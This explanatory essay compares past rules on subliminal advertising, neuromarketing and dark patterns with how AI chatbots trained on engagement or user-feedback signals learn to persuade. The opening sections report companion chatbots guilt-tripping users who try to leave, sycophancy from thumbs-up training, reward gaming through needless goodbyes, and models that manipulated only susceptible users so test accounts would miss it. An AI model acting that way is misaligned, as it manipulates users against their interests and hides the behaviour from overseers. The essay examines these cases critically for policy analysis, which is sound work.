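# What past rules on subliminal advertising and neuromarketing imply for trained persuasion

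## Three kinds of rule on influence, and what trained persuasion is

Trained persuasion is influence on users that an AI model learns because its training rewarded the results, whether or not the developer intended it. The subject is new, but regulators have long dealt with related practices. In 1957 a market researcher claimed to have raised a cinema's snack sales by flashing messages too briefly for the audience to notice. Since then authorities have had to decide how to handle hidden messages in broadcasts, neuromarketing (advertising tuned on measurements of the brain and body) and dark patterns (interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make). Their rules differ a good deal in what they forbid and what an enforcer has to prove.

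Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, an AI system that sustains a personal or emotional relationship with its user. For each message, the software drafts several replies and sends the one that a second model scores as most likely to keep the conversation going. The company regularly retrains this second model on new conversations. Nobody at the company has written instructions for handling goodbyes, but after some months the chatbot tends to tell users who say they have to go that they are leaving very early or that it will be lonely without them. Many of them stay a while longer.

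Both halves of this story have real counterparts. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Chai Research, the company behind the Chai companion app, that generated several candidate replies and sent the one a scoring model rated most engaging. Conversations grew by up to 70%, and user retention rose by more than 30%. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each app. Five of the apps answered 37.4% of these farewells with what two coders agreed was emotional manipulation. The sixth, a wellness app named Flourish, never responded manipulatively.

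Researchers have not established that training for engagement causes these apps' guilt-inducing goodbyes, as the example assumes. De Freitas and colleagues examined the apps' replies, not their training. Chai, whose published method is closest to the example, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps, at 13.5% (PolyBuzz had the highest, at 59%). The audit came two years after the Chai paper, though, so the company may have changed its system. Chai had also trained its chatbot on novels. Clingy lovers are common in fiction, so a model could learn guilt-inducing goodbyes from novels without being trained for engagement.

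### Technique, secrecy or result

A regulator could object to the guilty goodbye on three grounds. The first is the technique, since playing on guilt is a poor way to treat somebody whether or not it works. The second is secrecy, because the user reads every word but does not know that the software chose those words for their power to keep people from leaving. The third is the result: people give up time they had already decided to spend elsewhere. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, draw a similar distinction between process harm, which manipulation does simply by undermining a person's reasoning, and outcome harm, which arises only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

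These objections apply to different replies. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, and the researchers varied its answer. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. After a needy plea, in which the chatbot said it existed only for them and begged them not to go, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. After a bland hook, in which it said it had one more thing to tell them before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

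When other participants merely read these exchanges, the needy plea made them more willing to quit the app, warn others against it and hold the company liable. The hook had no significant effect on any of these, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A regulator would therefore probably start with the plea if it judged messages by technique, but with the hook if it judged them by results. Users would complain about pleas far more often than about hooks.

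It is debatable how bad the result is. Some of the extra chat was clearly unwanted. In a sample of the conversations that continued, 75.4% of participants repeated that they meant to leave, and enjoyment did not explain the added time. But a minute and a half is not much to lose. Months of use are a larger worry. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being through less contact with people, and points out that a pattern of use can carry risks even when no single exchange is harmful.

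A persuasion technique can be objectionable whether or not it works. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions. One companion had threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. A sample of 16 volunteers cannot show how common such threats are, but few people would need to know whether the user stayed before objecting to this one.

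### Three kinds of rule

A bright-line ban forbids a named technique or feature outright, with no need to prove harm in each case. With a speed limit, for example, the police have to prove only how fast the car was going, not that anyone was in danger. Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive works the same way. As the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, it prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications, so an authority that finds one in an advertisement can prove a breach even if the advertisement sold nothing. The drawback is that a ban covers only what its definition names. A ban on chatbots that plead with departing users would cover the needy line, which a transcript could prove, but would miss the hook.

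A disclosure rule allows a practice if someone tells the people exposed to it, or an authority, about it. For example, a bakery may sell cakes containing nuts as long as the label lists them. To prove a violation, an inspector must show that the cake contains nuts and that the label doesn't list them, but doesn't need to show that a customer fell ill. Such rules assume that the seller knows what is in the cake and that the customer can use the information.

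Chen and Hiniker describe remedies of this sort for online relationships. The dating company Match Group had lured users back with notices that somebody liked them. A permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission now requires it to make clearer disclosures, limits deceptive advertising, and makes it easier for users to cancel. Britain's 2023 Online Fraud Charter has platforms warn users when a message from an unknown account looks like a fraud risk. For the companion chatbot, the equivalent might be a notice that the software picks its replies to prolong the chat.

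An effects-based standard depends on what a practice does, or is likely to do, to people's decisions or welfare. In a noise nuisance case, for example, the council has to show how the drumming affects the neighbours. That takes more work than checking a car's speed, because the enforcer usually has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and then argue that the difference is large enough to matter. EU law has a test of this sort, material distortion, which covers practices that appreciably impair an informed decision and lead to a choice the person would not otherwise have made. A standard like this could cover the hook, as the experiment shows, but someone would have to argue that 82 extra seconds are enough to matter.

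Legislators also combine these types of rule. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act reads like a ban. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it as covering AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues note that the article applies only where the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An enforcer therefore has to show a technique, a distortion (intended or actual) and actual or likely harm, so the provision is harder to enforce than a bright-line ban and narrower than an effects-based standard.

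### Four forms of influence

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using a single word, often "subliminal" or "manipulative", for different things. A subliminal stimulus is a word, image or sound so brief or faint that the person cannot report having perceived it. Unnoticed influence occurs when a person perceives a message but does not recognise how it is affecting them. In deception by false statement, the person understands and believes a message that is untrue. In open argument, the speaker gives reasons that the listener can inspect and reject.

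A slogan flashed on a cinema screen for a few thousandths of a second is a subliminal stimulus if viewers cannot report it, even if it has no effect. If it stays on screen long enough for people to read, it is an ordinary advertisement.

A countdown timer on a shopping page is harder to classify. Everyone can see it, but it may hurry people in a way they do not notice, and that effect is unnoticed influence. The timer gives true information if the offer really ends when the clock reaches zero, but it is a false statement if the clock restarts for the next visitor.

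How flattery is classified depends on the listener. A compliment may be sincere, and the listener may know they are being flattered. It becomes unnoticed influence when they attribute their warm feelings to the merits of the flatterer's proposal. A well-argued speech is open argument however many minds it changes, unless the speaker makes up a statistic. A very persuasive model might, in principle, also persuade mainly by giving good reasons.

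An enforcer needs different evidence in each of these cases. They can check for the flashed slogan by looking at the film. For the timer, they have to look at the seller's records, and for flattery, they need some knowledge of what happened in the listener's mind.

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, which are not binding, draw the lines differently. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, they count as subliminal any technique that leaves the person unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. This covers unnoticed influence as well as hidden images and, on a broad reading, the countdown timer too. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and they treat deception as one form of it. They distinguish manipulation from coercion, which removes options, and from nudging, which rearranges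 them.

The guilty goodbye is mostly unnoticed influence. Users can read the message and may well sense that something is off (one participant in the experiment called the chatbot's reply creepy), but they can't tell from the wording how the software selected it. The message may also be false, if the chatbot isn't lonely or has no "one more thing" to say.

### How user signals shape a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning, the stage that matters here. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes replies to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model tends to produce more of whatever the high-scoring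 replies had in common, and no one has to specify what made them good.

The scores can be based on a preference signal, which is a judgement such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, or on an engagement signal, which is a behavioural measure such as session length, return visits or the chance that the user replies. Engagement signals are implicit responses, meaning that users do not deliberately report them as they do when they click a heart to give an opinion. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) treated replies as a signal when they developed Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users cannot score every draft a model produces in training, so developers build a reward model, which predicts the signal, and use its predictions as the score.

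Those predictions can be used at more than one point. Chai's system used the reward model to filter finished drafts, as in the opening example, without changing the chatbot itself. Nie and colleagues used predicted replies and predicted thumbs-up to help choose answers for the next round of training data. They decided not to use them as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because a model could too easily game them. For instance, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a model trained to get them will become more flattering. Their main reward came from annotators instead, but these annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, so the two kinds of signal were not very different.

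Training can produce behavior that surprises the people who chose the reward signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models for Meta's AI assistant partly on the predicted chance of a heart reaction. The most strongly trained version collected 28% more hearts. It also began saying goodbye for no reason, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Nobody wrote this tactic into the model, and it is the opposite of the guilty goodbye because it ends chats. Rewarding continued conversation might well have the opposite effect, though Han and colleagues did not test this.

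A better-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks this probably contributed, along with other changes. Most of its tests before launch had looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

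### What made the older rules workable

Whether an old rule carries over to trained models depends on whether they share the features that made it workable. A ban suited the flashed slogan because somebody put it there on purpose, an inspector could find it on the film, and every viewer in the cinema was shown the same one. A trained model has nothing comparable to the film for an inspector to check, and its tactics can differ from one user to the next. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which models trained on user approval learned to manipulate the susceptible 2% of users and behave properly with the rest. An inspector with a few test accounts could easily miss the manipulation.

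People can disclose only what they know about. A shop knows whether its countdown timer is genuine. Meta's researchers knew they had trained the model on heart reactions, but they discovered its needless goodbyes by examining its output afterwards.

The effects of trained persuasion may be easier to establish than those of subliminal advertising or neuromarketing, because chatbot companies routinely measure how their products affect users. Nie and colleagues randomly assigned users to a new model or the current one and compared the groups after a week. Engagement among active users was up to 19.4% higher with the new model. An authority with access to such tests would already have much of the evidence on time spent, but it would need other evidence on whether the extra time benefited those users.

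## How subliminal advertising came to be banned

James Vicary, a market researcher, announced at a press conference in New York on 12 September 1957 that his new company, Subliminal Projection, had been flashing two messages over the feature film at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. One told the audience to eat popcorn and the other to drink Coca-Cola. Each flash lasted 1/3,000 of a second, and they came five seconds apart. He said that over six weeks and some 45,000 customers, popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. He had no randomised comparisons like Meta's to support these figures.

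### The popcorn figures

Those numbers come from *Advertising Age*'s 1957 report, which Saegert's *Advertising, Subliminal* quotes at length. The trade weekly *Broadcasting Telecasting* (1957) printed the same popcorn figure that November. Other accounts differ. Within weeks of the announcement, *Time* reported a 57.7% rise for popcorn. The marketing magazine *B&T* swaps the figures for the two products, and *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from 1982–83, dates the test to 1956. The 1957 trade press is the best authority on all three points, but it only reported what Vicary told journalists, because he never published a study.

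Saegert points out that Vicary mentioned no control group and no earlier sales figures from comparable days. Hot weather, a more popular film or a better-stocked counter could each have raised popcorn sales. The audience figure is also doubtful. Messaris (2013), in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*, reports that Vicary gave it as 45,699, which would be nearly 1,100 people a day. The historian Charles Acland, whose book Messaris was reviewing, suspects this was a "wild estimate".

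Engineers at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had a different doubt, about whether television could flash a message briefly enough to go unnoticed. Broadcasting Telecasting explained that a television image stays up for about a thirtieth of a second, a hundred times longer than Vicary's flash, so viewers would probably notice something even if they could not read it. Vicary replied that his company had solved the problem but declined to say how. By most later accounts, he repeated his test under controlled conditions for the Psychological Corporation, a research firm, and sales did not rise.

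In another interview with *Advertising Age*, in 1962, Vicary conceded that he had had only a small amount of data, which Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* quotes him as calling "too small to be meaningful". Fairleigh Dickinson University's *A Congressional Matter* quotes him as saying that all he had achieved was "to put a new word into common usage". Many later writers say he confessed to inventing the experiment. He does not admit that in the quoted words, but they are hard to reconcile with the original story, since six weeks of sales to 45,699 people would not have been a small amount of data.

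By then the ban was four years old. Broadcasters and regulators had acted on a claim they could not check and that some of them did not believe.

### From a request to a rule

The public reaction was fierce. *The Nation* called subliminal advertising "the most alarming and outrageous discovery since Mr. Gatling invented his gun". About 20 members of Congress wrote to the FCC. William Dawson, a Republican from Utah, led the campaign against what he called the "secret pitch" and warned that a totalitarian government could use it.

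People proposed several remedies that winter. Dawson wanted to outlaw the technique. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, was interested in whether the method itself was improper and whether particular hidden messages made false claims or disparaged competitors. Vicary proposed disclosure instead: according to Elliston's *The Subliminal Scares*, he promised at a demonstration for congressmen and the FCC in January 1958 to insist that stations tell viewers in advance. He also called his invention "a very weak persuader" and said he would fight an outright ban in the Supreme Court on free-speech grounds. After watching the popcorn messages, Senator Charles Potter of Michigan said he thought he wanted a hot dog, but he still wanted the technique kept off television until regulations existed.

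The FCC did little. Its chairman, John Doerfer, told the congressmen that the law forbade the commission to censor broadcasts, although it could review a station's overall programming when the station's licence came up for renewal. He was not sure that the commission had full jurisdiction. In its public notice, the commission only recommended "caution in using the new technique".

In November 1957 the broadcasters' trade association, soon to be renamed the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), asked its roughly 300 member television stations not to use subliminal messages pending "review and consideration". Its memo focused on how the public might react to advertising that people could not consciously accept or reject. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* reports that the networks and the NAB turned the request into a ban in June 1958. The clause in the NAB's television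 code covered any attempt to convey information by messages "below the threshold of normal awareness". The code was voluntary, and the main penalty for breaking it was losing the right to display the association's seal.

The public may have been calmer than the editorials suggested. Elliston describes a May 1958 survey in which 42% of respondents had heard of the technique. Those who had were evenly split on whether it was ethical, and 69% said they would watch a programme they knew contained it.

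A few stations had already tried subliminal messages. WTWO in Bangor, Maine, flashed a message asking viewers to write in if they had seen it. Broadcasting Telecasting reported that on radio, WCCO in Minneapolis–St. Paul ran very short "Phantom Spots" to promote its own programmes, and KLTI in Longview, Texas, was selling something similar to advertisers. A rule that mentioned only images on a screen would not have covered the radio spots.

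Congress passed no law against subliminal advertising. Dawson's campaign failed, and so did a bill from James Wright of Texas to outlaw devices that advertised or indoctrinated by making an impression on the subconscious mind. A House subcommittee held a hearing on "subliminal communication technology" as late as August 1984, but no law followed.

In 1958, Britain's Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, the agencies' trade body, forbade its members to use subliminal advertising. The Television Act 1964 then required the Independent Television Authority, which oversaw commercial television, to exclude from its programmes and advertisements any technical device that used "images of very brief duration or... any other means" to influence an audience "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has been done".

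Read literally, the words "any other means" and "fully aware" extended the British ban beyond subliminal stimuli to things people could perceive but whose influence they did not notice, such as a countdown timer. Most television advertising relies on music, attractive people and repetition, which viewers perceive without necessarily recognising their effect, yet nobody seems to have thought that Parliament had banned such advertising.

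In the United States the voluntary code held until Christmas 1973, when viewers complained about a television commercial for Husker-Du, a children's game, that flashed the words "GET IT" too briefly for people to notice easily. The advertiser, the Premium Corporation of America, blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at a production house in Minneapolis and withdrew the commercial. Several stations had broadcast it despite the code, and the FCC and the FTC received complaints.

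The FCC responded on 24 January 1974 with a policy statement. It declared that subliminal techniques were contrary to the public interest and to a station's obligations as a licensee, and that such broadcasts, effective or not, "clearly are intended to be deceptive". By objecting to the intent to deceive, the FCC answered the argument that the technique did not work. The statement was not a regulation with a penalty, however. FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* shows that the matching entry in the federal rulebook, section 73.4250, only cited the 1974 notice and a 1977 information bulletin.

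Canada's broadcasting regulator followed in the mid-1970s with a rule that barred stations from knowingly broadcasting advertising that used a "subliminal device". This meant a technical device used to convey, or try to convey, a message to a person who was unaware of the device or of the message's substance. The word "knowingly" protected stations that had been fooled by an advertiser.

### The rules now in force

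The EU's ban dates from the 1989 directive on cross-border television and is now in Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. Under it, audiovisual commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques", a term the directive does not define. Since 2018 the article has also applied to advertising that video-sharing platforms sell or arrange themselves. The European Commission must deliver an evaluation of the directive by 19 December 2026, with proposals for revision if it thinks them necessary.

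Britain's Communications Act 2003 repeats the 1964 wording with small changes, and the media regulator Ofcom applies it to programmes through its Broadcasting Code. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) administers a separate code for broadcast advertising, which bars very brief images and any other technique "likely to influence consumers" without their being fully aware of what has been done.

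American alcohol advertising has its own rule on subliminal techniques, which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms adopted in 1984 after a 1979 petition from a campaign group called Action on Deceptive Subliminals and a hearing in 1981. Much of the pressure came from the writer Wilson Bryan Key, who claimed to find sexual words and images in drink advertisements. Messaris reproduces his best-known example, a gin advertisement in which the reflections on three ice cubes are supposed to spell "SEX". But the rule defines subliminal techniques as images or sounds "of a very brief nature" that people cannot perceive at a normal level of awareness. It therefore seems not to cover the kind of picture Key complained about, because a printed image stays in view.

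FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) removes from the rulebook the whole list of policy references that included section 73.4250, the entry for the 1974 policy, on the ground that the list existed only for convenience. The order states that the repeal "will not eliminate the policies at issue", so by the commission's account the 1974 policy survives, though it would be harder to find. The version in the Federal Register, FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete; Removal of Obsolete Regulations* (2025), set 20 October 2025 as the effective date unless significant objections arrived first.

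| Rule | Technique | What an enforcer must show | Who is liable | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, Article 9 | "Subliminal techniques" in commercial communications, with no definition | That the advertisement used one | Broadcasters and on-demand services; video platforms for advertising they sell or arrange | Each member state decides |
| Ofcom Broadcasting Code | Any technique that exploits the possibility of influencing people who are not fully aware of it | Use of the technique, whether or not it worked | Broadcasters | A fine of up to £250,000 or 5% of qualifying revenue, whichever is greater, for most commercial television licensees; loss of the licence in serious cases |
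| UK broadcast advertising code | Very brief images, or another technique likely to influence people who are not fully aware of it | Use of a brief image; for other techniques, likely influence too | Broadcasters, with advertisers bearing the practical cost | Withdrawal of the advertisement; referral to Ofcom |
| FCC policy of 1974 | "Subliminal perception" in any broadcast | Use of the technique, which the FCC presumes to be deceptive in intent | Station licensees | Mainly a mark against the station when its licence comes up for renewal |
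| US alcohol advertising rule | Images or sounds too brief to perceive at a normal level of awareness | That the advertisement conveyed a message this way or attempted to | Producers, importers and wholesalers | Suspension or loss of a federal permit; a fine of up to $1,000 per offence |

None of these rules requires proof that a hidden message changed what anyone bought or believed. The British advertising code comes closest, but it requires only that the message be likely to influence people. The rules differ more on intent. Article 9 does not mention it, the FCC's reasoning depends on the broadcast being intentionally deceptive, and the alcohol rule covers failed attempts.

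Except for the alcohol rule, these rules apply mainly to whoever transmits the message, not to the person who made it. This is convenient for regulators because stations hold licences and keep recordings, but it works less well when a station did not know what it was transmitting.

### What happened when somebody complained

The FCC's policy had its most public test during the 2000 presidential election. A Republican National Committee commercial attacked Al Gore's prescription drug plan, and the word "RATS", a fragment of "bureaucrats", appeared on the screen for a split second. Republicans said the flash was meant to make the advertisement more visually interesting. Democratic senators Ron Wyden and John Breaux complained to the FCC.

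The commission had no power over the campaign and could only write to the television stations. It asked 217 of them, according to CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt*, whether they had run the commercial, how often, and whether anybody there had known about the word. In its letter, the commission quoted the 1974 policy but said it had "made no determination". The Enforcement Bureau answered the senators in 2001 in a letter catalogued as FCC's *Honorable Ron Wyden and Honorable John B. Breaux*, and the commission penalised nobody.

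If a station's staff had not noticed the word, they had not intended to deceive anyone, and the commission had no authority over the people who might have. The advertisement also may not have been subliminal in the strict sense. When Messaris flashed each of Vicary's slogans for a thirtieth of a second during a film clip, viewers could tell that something had appeared even when they could not read it.

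Article 9 would probably not have applied to the commercial, because a party's attack on its opponent is not normally a commercial communication. Ofcom's rule would have been the easiest to enforce, because it covers everything a broadcaster transmits, regardless of what the station knew. However, Britain bans paid political advertising on television anyway.

The leading American court case concerned recorded music rather than broadcasting. In 1985 two young men in Nevada shot themselves after listening to the band Judas Priest. One died then and the other three years later. Their families sued the band and CBS Records, alleging that a song contained the hidden words "do it". Before the trial, Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead ruled that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, did not protect subliminal messages and so did not bar the claim. He reasoned that people who do not know they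 are receiving a message cannot weigh or answer it, so it contributes nothing to the exchange of ideas. He also thought it invaded the listener's privacy.

The families still lost. In his August 1990 judgment, Whitehead accepted that a listener could hear something like "do it" in the recording, but he found that it was an accidental combination of sounds, including the singer's breathing and a guitar. He also found that the research before him did not establish that subliminal stimuli could cause a suicide. The families had to prove both intent and causation because they were claiming damages, whereas a regulator enforcing Article 9 would not have to prove either.

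His ruling on speech is the closest any court has come to settling the Supreme Court fight that Vicary threatened, which never took place. As a trial court's decision, it binds no other court, but a federal court in Georgia took a similar view the following year in a suit against Ozzy Osbourne, though it found no hidden message in the song. A ban on subliminal messages would therefore probably survive a constitutional challenge in the United States. The reasoning depends on the listener not knowing there is a message, so it would not obviously extend to words that people read or hear in the ordinary way.

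One of the few findings that a broadcaster broke a rule on subliminal advertising came from Australia, and no British case has become as well known. In 2007 Network Ten's broadcast of the ARIA music awards included sponsors' logos in very fast cuts. *Media Watch*, a programme on the public broadcaster ABC, slowed the recording down and showed the logos to its viewers. In 2008 the Australian regulator found that Ten had broken the commercial television code, whose clause on messages "below or near the threshold of normal awareness" closely resembles the American broadcasters' wording of 1958. Because the clause included the word "near", the regulator did not have to argue over whether a few viewers might have noticed a logo.

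### Why the ban lasted

No industry had a reason to lobby for repeal of the ban. Broadcasters had never earned much from subliminal advertising, and in 1957 they feared that a reputation for it would damage the advertising they did sell. Some in the advertising trade doubted its value from the start. Weir (1957), an agency executive, asked that December whether the technique was worth having. The trade was still dismissive four decades later, after the "RATS" commercial. In Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Industry sees hidden-message ad talk as undisguised hooey*, the *Advertising Age* critic Bob Garfield says that "nobody bothers with it".

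The ban also took nothing useful away from anyone, because an ordinary message could convey anything honest that a subliminal one could, at least as well. A Los Angeles station flashed "DRIVE SAFELY" during the news, and Vicary suggested "Fight Polio", but a station could say either openly, and viewers are more likely to take in a message they can read. Legislators therefore did not have to write exceptions or weigh benefits against harms. It would be much harder to say that a ban on warmth or agreement in chatbots took away nothing useful, because users often want them.

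The ban also applied mainly to broadcasting, so it did not affect some businesses that paid to use subliminal messages. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* describes a device that mixed phrases such as "I will not steal" into the background music of shops, for $4,800 a year. The note's author accepts claims about the power of hidden messages that researchers have not confirmed, but the device was a real commercial product. If the ban had covered shops, someone might have fought it.

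Enforcement was also easy, at least for a flashed word, which anyone can find by stepping through a recording frame by frame, as *Media Watch* did. A subliminal campaign would also be hard to keep secret. Saegert notes that the advertiser, its lawyers, the agency and the technicians would all have to take part, and any one of them could talk.

A producer can also superimpose a very faint image on the film and leave it there, rather than inserting a brief flash. Two researchers at Indiana University did this on local television in 1958, with a message telling viewers to watch a newscaster named Frank Edwards. According to a report for Senator Wendell Anderson, quoted in the same law review note, slow playback reveals brief flashes but cannot isolate faint images. Computer enhancement has since made faint images easier to find, but an inspector still has to suspect that one is there.

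The scarcity of cases is weak evidence that the ban deterred anyone. Inspectors might have missed some messages, and a few advertisers might have held back for fear of being caught. But most advertisers probably avoided the technique because they saw no profit in it, and would have done so without a ban.

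## Whether messages below awareness change behaviour

Most advertisers thought subliminal messages would not sell anything, and the experiments since 1957 mostly support that view. The experiments do not fully settle the question, partly because a researcher has to show both that people did not perceive the message and that it affected them anyway. Researchers have had more trouble showing the first.

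### Measuring unawareness

Asking people whether they saw a flashed word tends to exaggerate how many were unaware of it, because someone who glimpsed the word may say no if they are unsure. A detection task is stricter. The researcher shows the word on half the trials and nothing on the rest, and the participant must answer "yes" or "no" every time, guessing if necessary.

A "yes" when the word was there is a hit, and a "yes" when it was not is a false alarm. The hit rate means little by itself, because a person who always answers "yes" scores 100%. Researchers therefore combine the two rates in a sensitivity index:

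d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who says "yes" equally often whether or not the word is there has a d′ of zero. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and can see the word fairly well.

Suppose a volunteer sits through 100 trials with the word and 100 without it, and scores 55 hits and 50 false alarms. Since z(0.55) is about 0.13 and z(0.50) is 0, d′ is about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.47, so the result is consistent with both guessing and a faint ability to see the word. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true d′ of 0.13 from zero, the researcher would need about 1,600 trials of each kind.

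Small tests of awareness have misled researchers. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes an analysis of 67 experiments on whether people can learn visual patterns without knowing it. None had found significant awareness, but when Shanks and two colleagues pooled the results, they clearly showed that participants had some awareness of the patterns. The average test had a power of about 0.2, so it would have detected real awareness only about one time in five.

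The detection task is a direct measure, because the question is about the word itself. Researchers also need an indirect measure of whether the word had any influence, usually an implicit response such as how quickly the person recognises the next word or what they choose afterwards. The evidence for subliminal influence is strongest when the indirect measure shows an effect and d′ is zero in a large, careful test.

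### Choosing the unaware participants afterwards

In many experiments, some participants see the hidden word. Shanks argues that setting them aside and analysing only the people who scored zero or below on the awareness test can produce apparent evidence of unconscious influence where there is none.

The reason is regression to the mean. The pupils who score lowest on a short spelling test include some poor spellers and some decent spellers who had a bad day, so they will usually do better next time. In the same way, the people who score zero on an awareness test include some who saw a few of the words but guessed badly, so the group's average awareness is above zero. If the words affected this group, it may be because some of its members saw them.

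Shanks illustrates the problem with 200 simulated participants. The hidden stimulus had an average effect of about 100 on the indirect measure (milliseconds of reaction time, say), and the average awareness score was 0.3. Effect and awareness were only weakly correlated (r = 0.28). Among participants who scored zero or below on awareness, the effect still averaged 64.

This happens because a person's expected effect is r times their awareness score, when both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The least aware quarter of the simulated participants were about 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness, so their effect should be only 0.28 × 1.3, or 0.36, standard deviations below average. When the average effect is well above zero, theirs will be too.

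In *Do Subliminal Stimuli Enter the Mind Unnoticed*, Greenwald and Draine propose keeping all participants in the analysis. The researcher fits a line relating the effect to awareness and uses it to estimate the effect at zero awareness. This avoids selecting participants by their awareness scores, but random error in those scores flattens the line, which can make the effect at zero awareness look larger than it is.

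Psychologists still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin, 2021) uses simulations to argue that Shanks overestimates it. A reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, defends the original criticism. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from rival camps, who agreed on ten recommendations but listed nine unresolved issues. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips expects the disagreement to continue even if everyone follows the recommendations, because he thinks it is about theory.

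A regulator who had to prove that viewers were unaware of a message would need to take a side in this dispute. The British broadcasting rules partly avoid this problem by referring to images "of very brief duration", which an inspector can time.

### From reaction times to purchases

The best-established effects of subliminal messages are very small and brief. In *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) found that a hidden word could influence how people judged the meaning of the next word they saw. But the second word had to follow within about a tenth of a second, and the researchers detected no effect of the hidden word on the next trial. It's hard to see how an effect like this could lead someone in a cinema to go and buy popcorn.

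The effects of familiar logos may last longer. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013) flashed logos such as McDonald's for 17 milliseconds, then asked people to decide whether a string of letters was a word. When a matching brand name followed a third of a second later, people recognised it 55 milliseconds faster than an unrelated brand name. When it followed after five seconds, they were still about 25 milliseconds faster. However, only 24 people took part in this condition, and the task involved no purchases. The researchers also describe these logos as "minimally conscious" rather than fully hidden.

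Tests on real audiences and customers have not supported claims that subliminal messages change behaviour. Vokey's *Subliminal Messages* describes a 1958 broadcast in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Phone Now" 352 times. Calls did not increase, and no viewer guessed the message.

Subliminal self-help tapes also failed to produce their advertised effects. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) gave commercial tapes to 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem, and had them listen for a month. The researchers swapped the labels on some of the memory and self-esteem tapes to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the listener's expectations. Everyone improved a little on both measures, whichever tape they used. Some people believed they had gained whatever the label promised,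 so a customer could sincerely recommend a tape that had not worked.

In Skeptical Inquirer (1999), Epley and colleagues accept that some subliminal stimuli have effects. They exclude self-help tapes, backward messages in music and words hidden in pictures, because research had shown that none of them worked. The last group includes the words Wilson Bryan Key claimed to see in the ice cubes in advertisements.

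*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) pooled 23 results from nine articles on whether hidden brand names or images changed which products people chose or preferred. The average effect was 0.0045 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.07. After Trappey removed two results that fitted badly with the rest, the average rose to 0.12, which is comparable to raising the share of people who choose a product from 47% to 53%.

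The higher figure deserves less trust because the two results Trappey removed came from one study and both counted against the technique. The first figure is also less precise than it looks, because the total sample of 3,565 seems to count the same people several times. A group of 425 appears four times in the list, and a group of 106 appears ten times.

### Thirst and the choice of a drink

An average near zero could hide an effect on a few people. According to Broadcasting Telecasting, Vicary told the trade press that his messages reached only viewers who were "psychologically receptive". Psychologists later tested the more precise idea that a hidden message about drinks works on people who are already thirsty.

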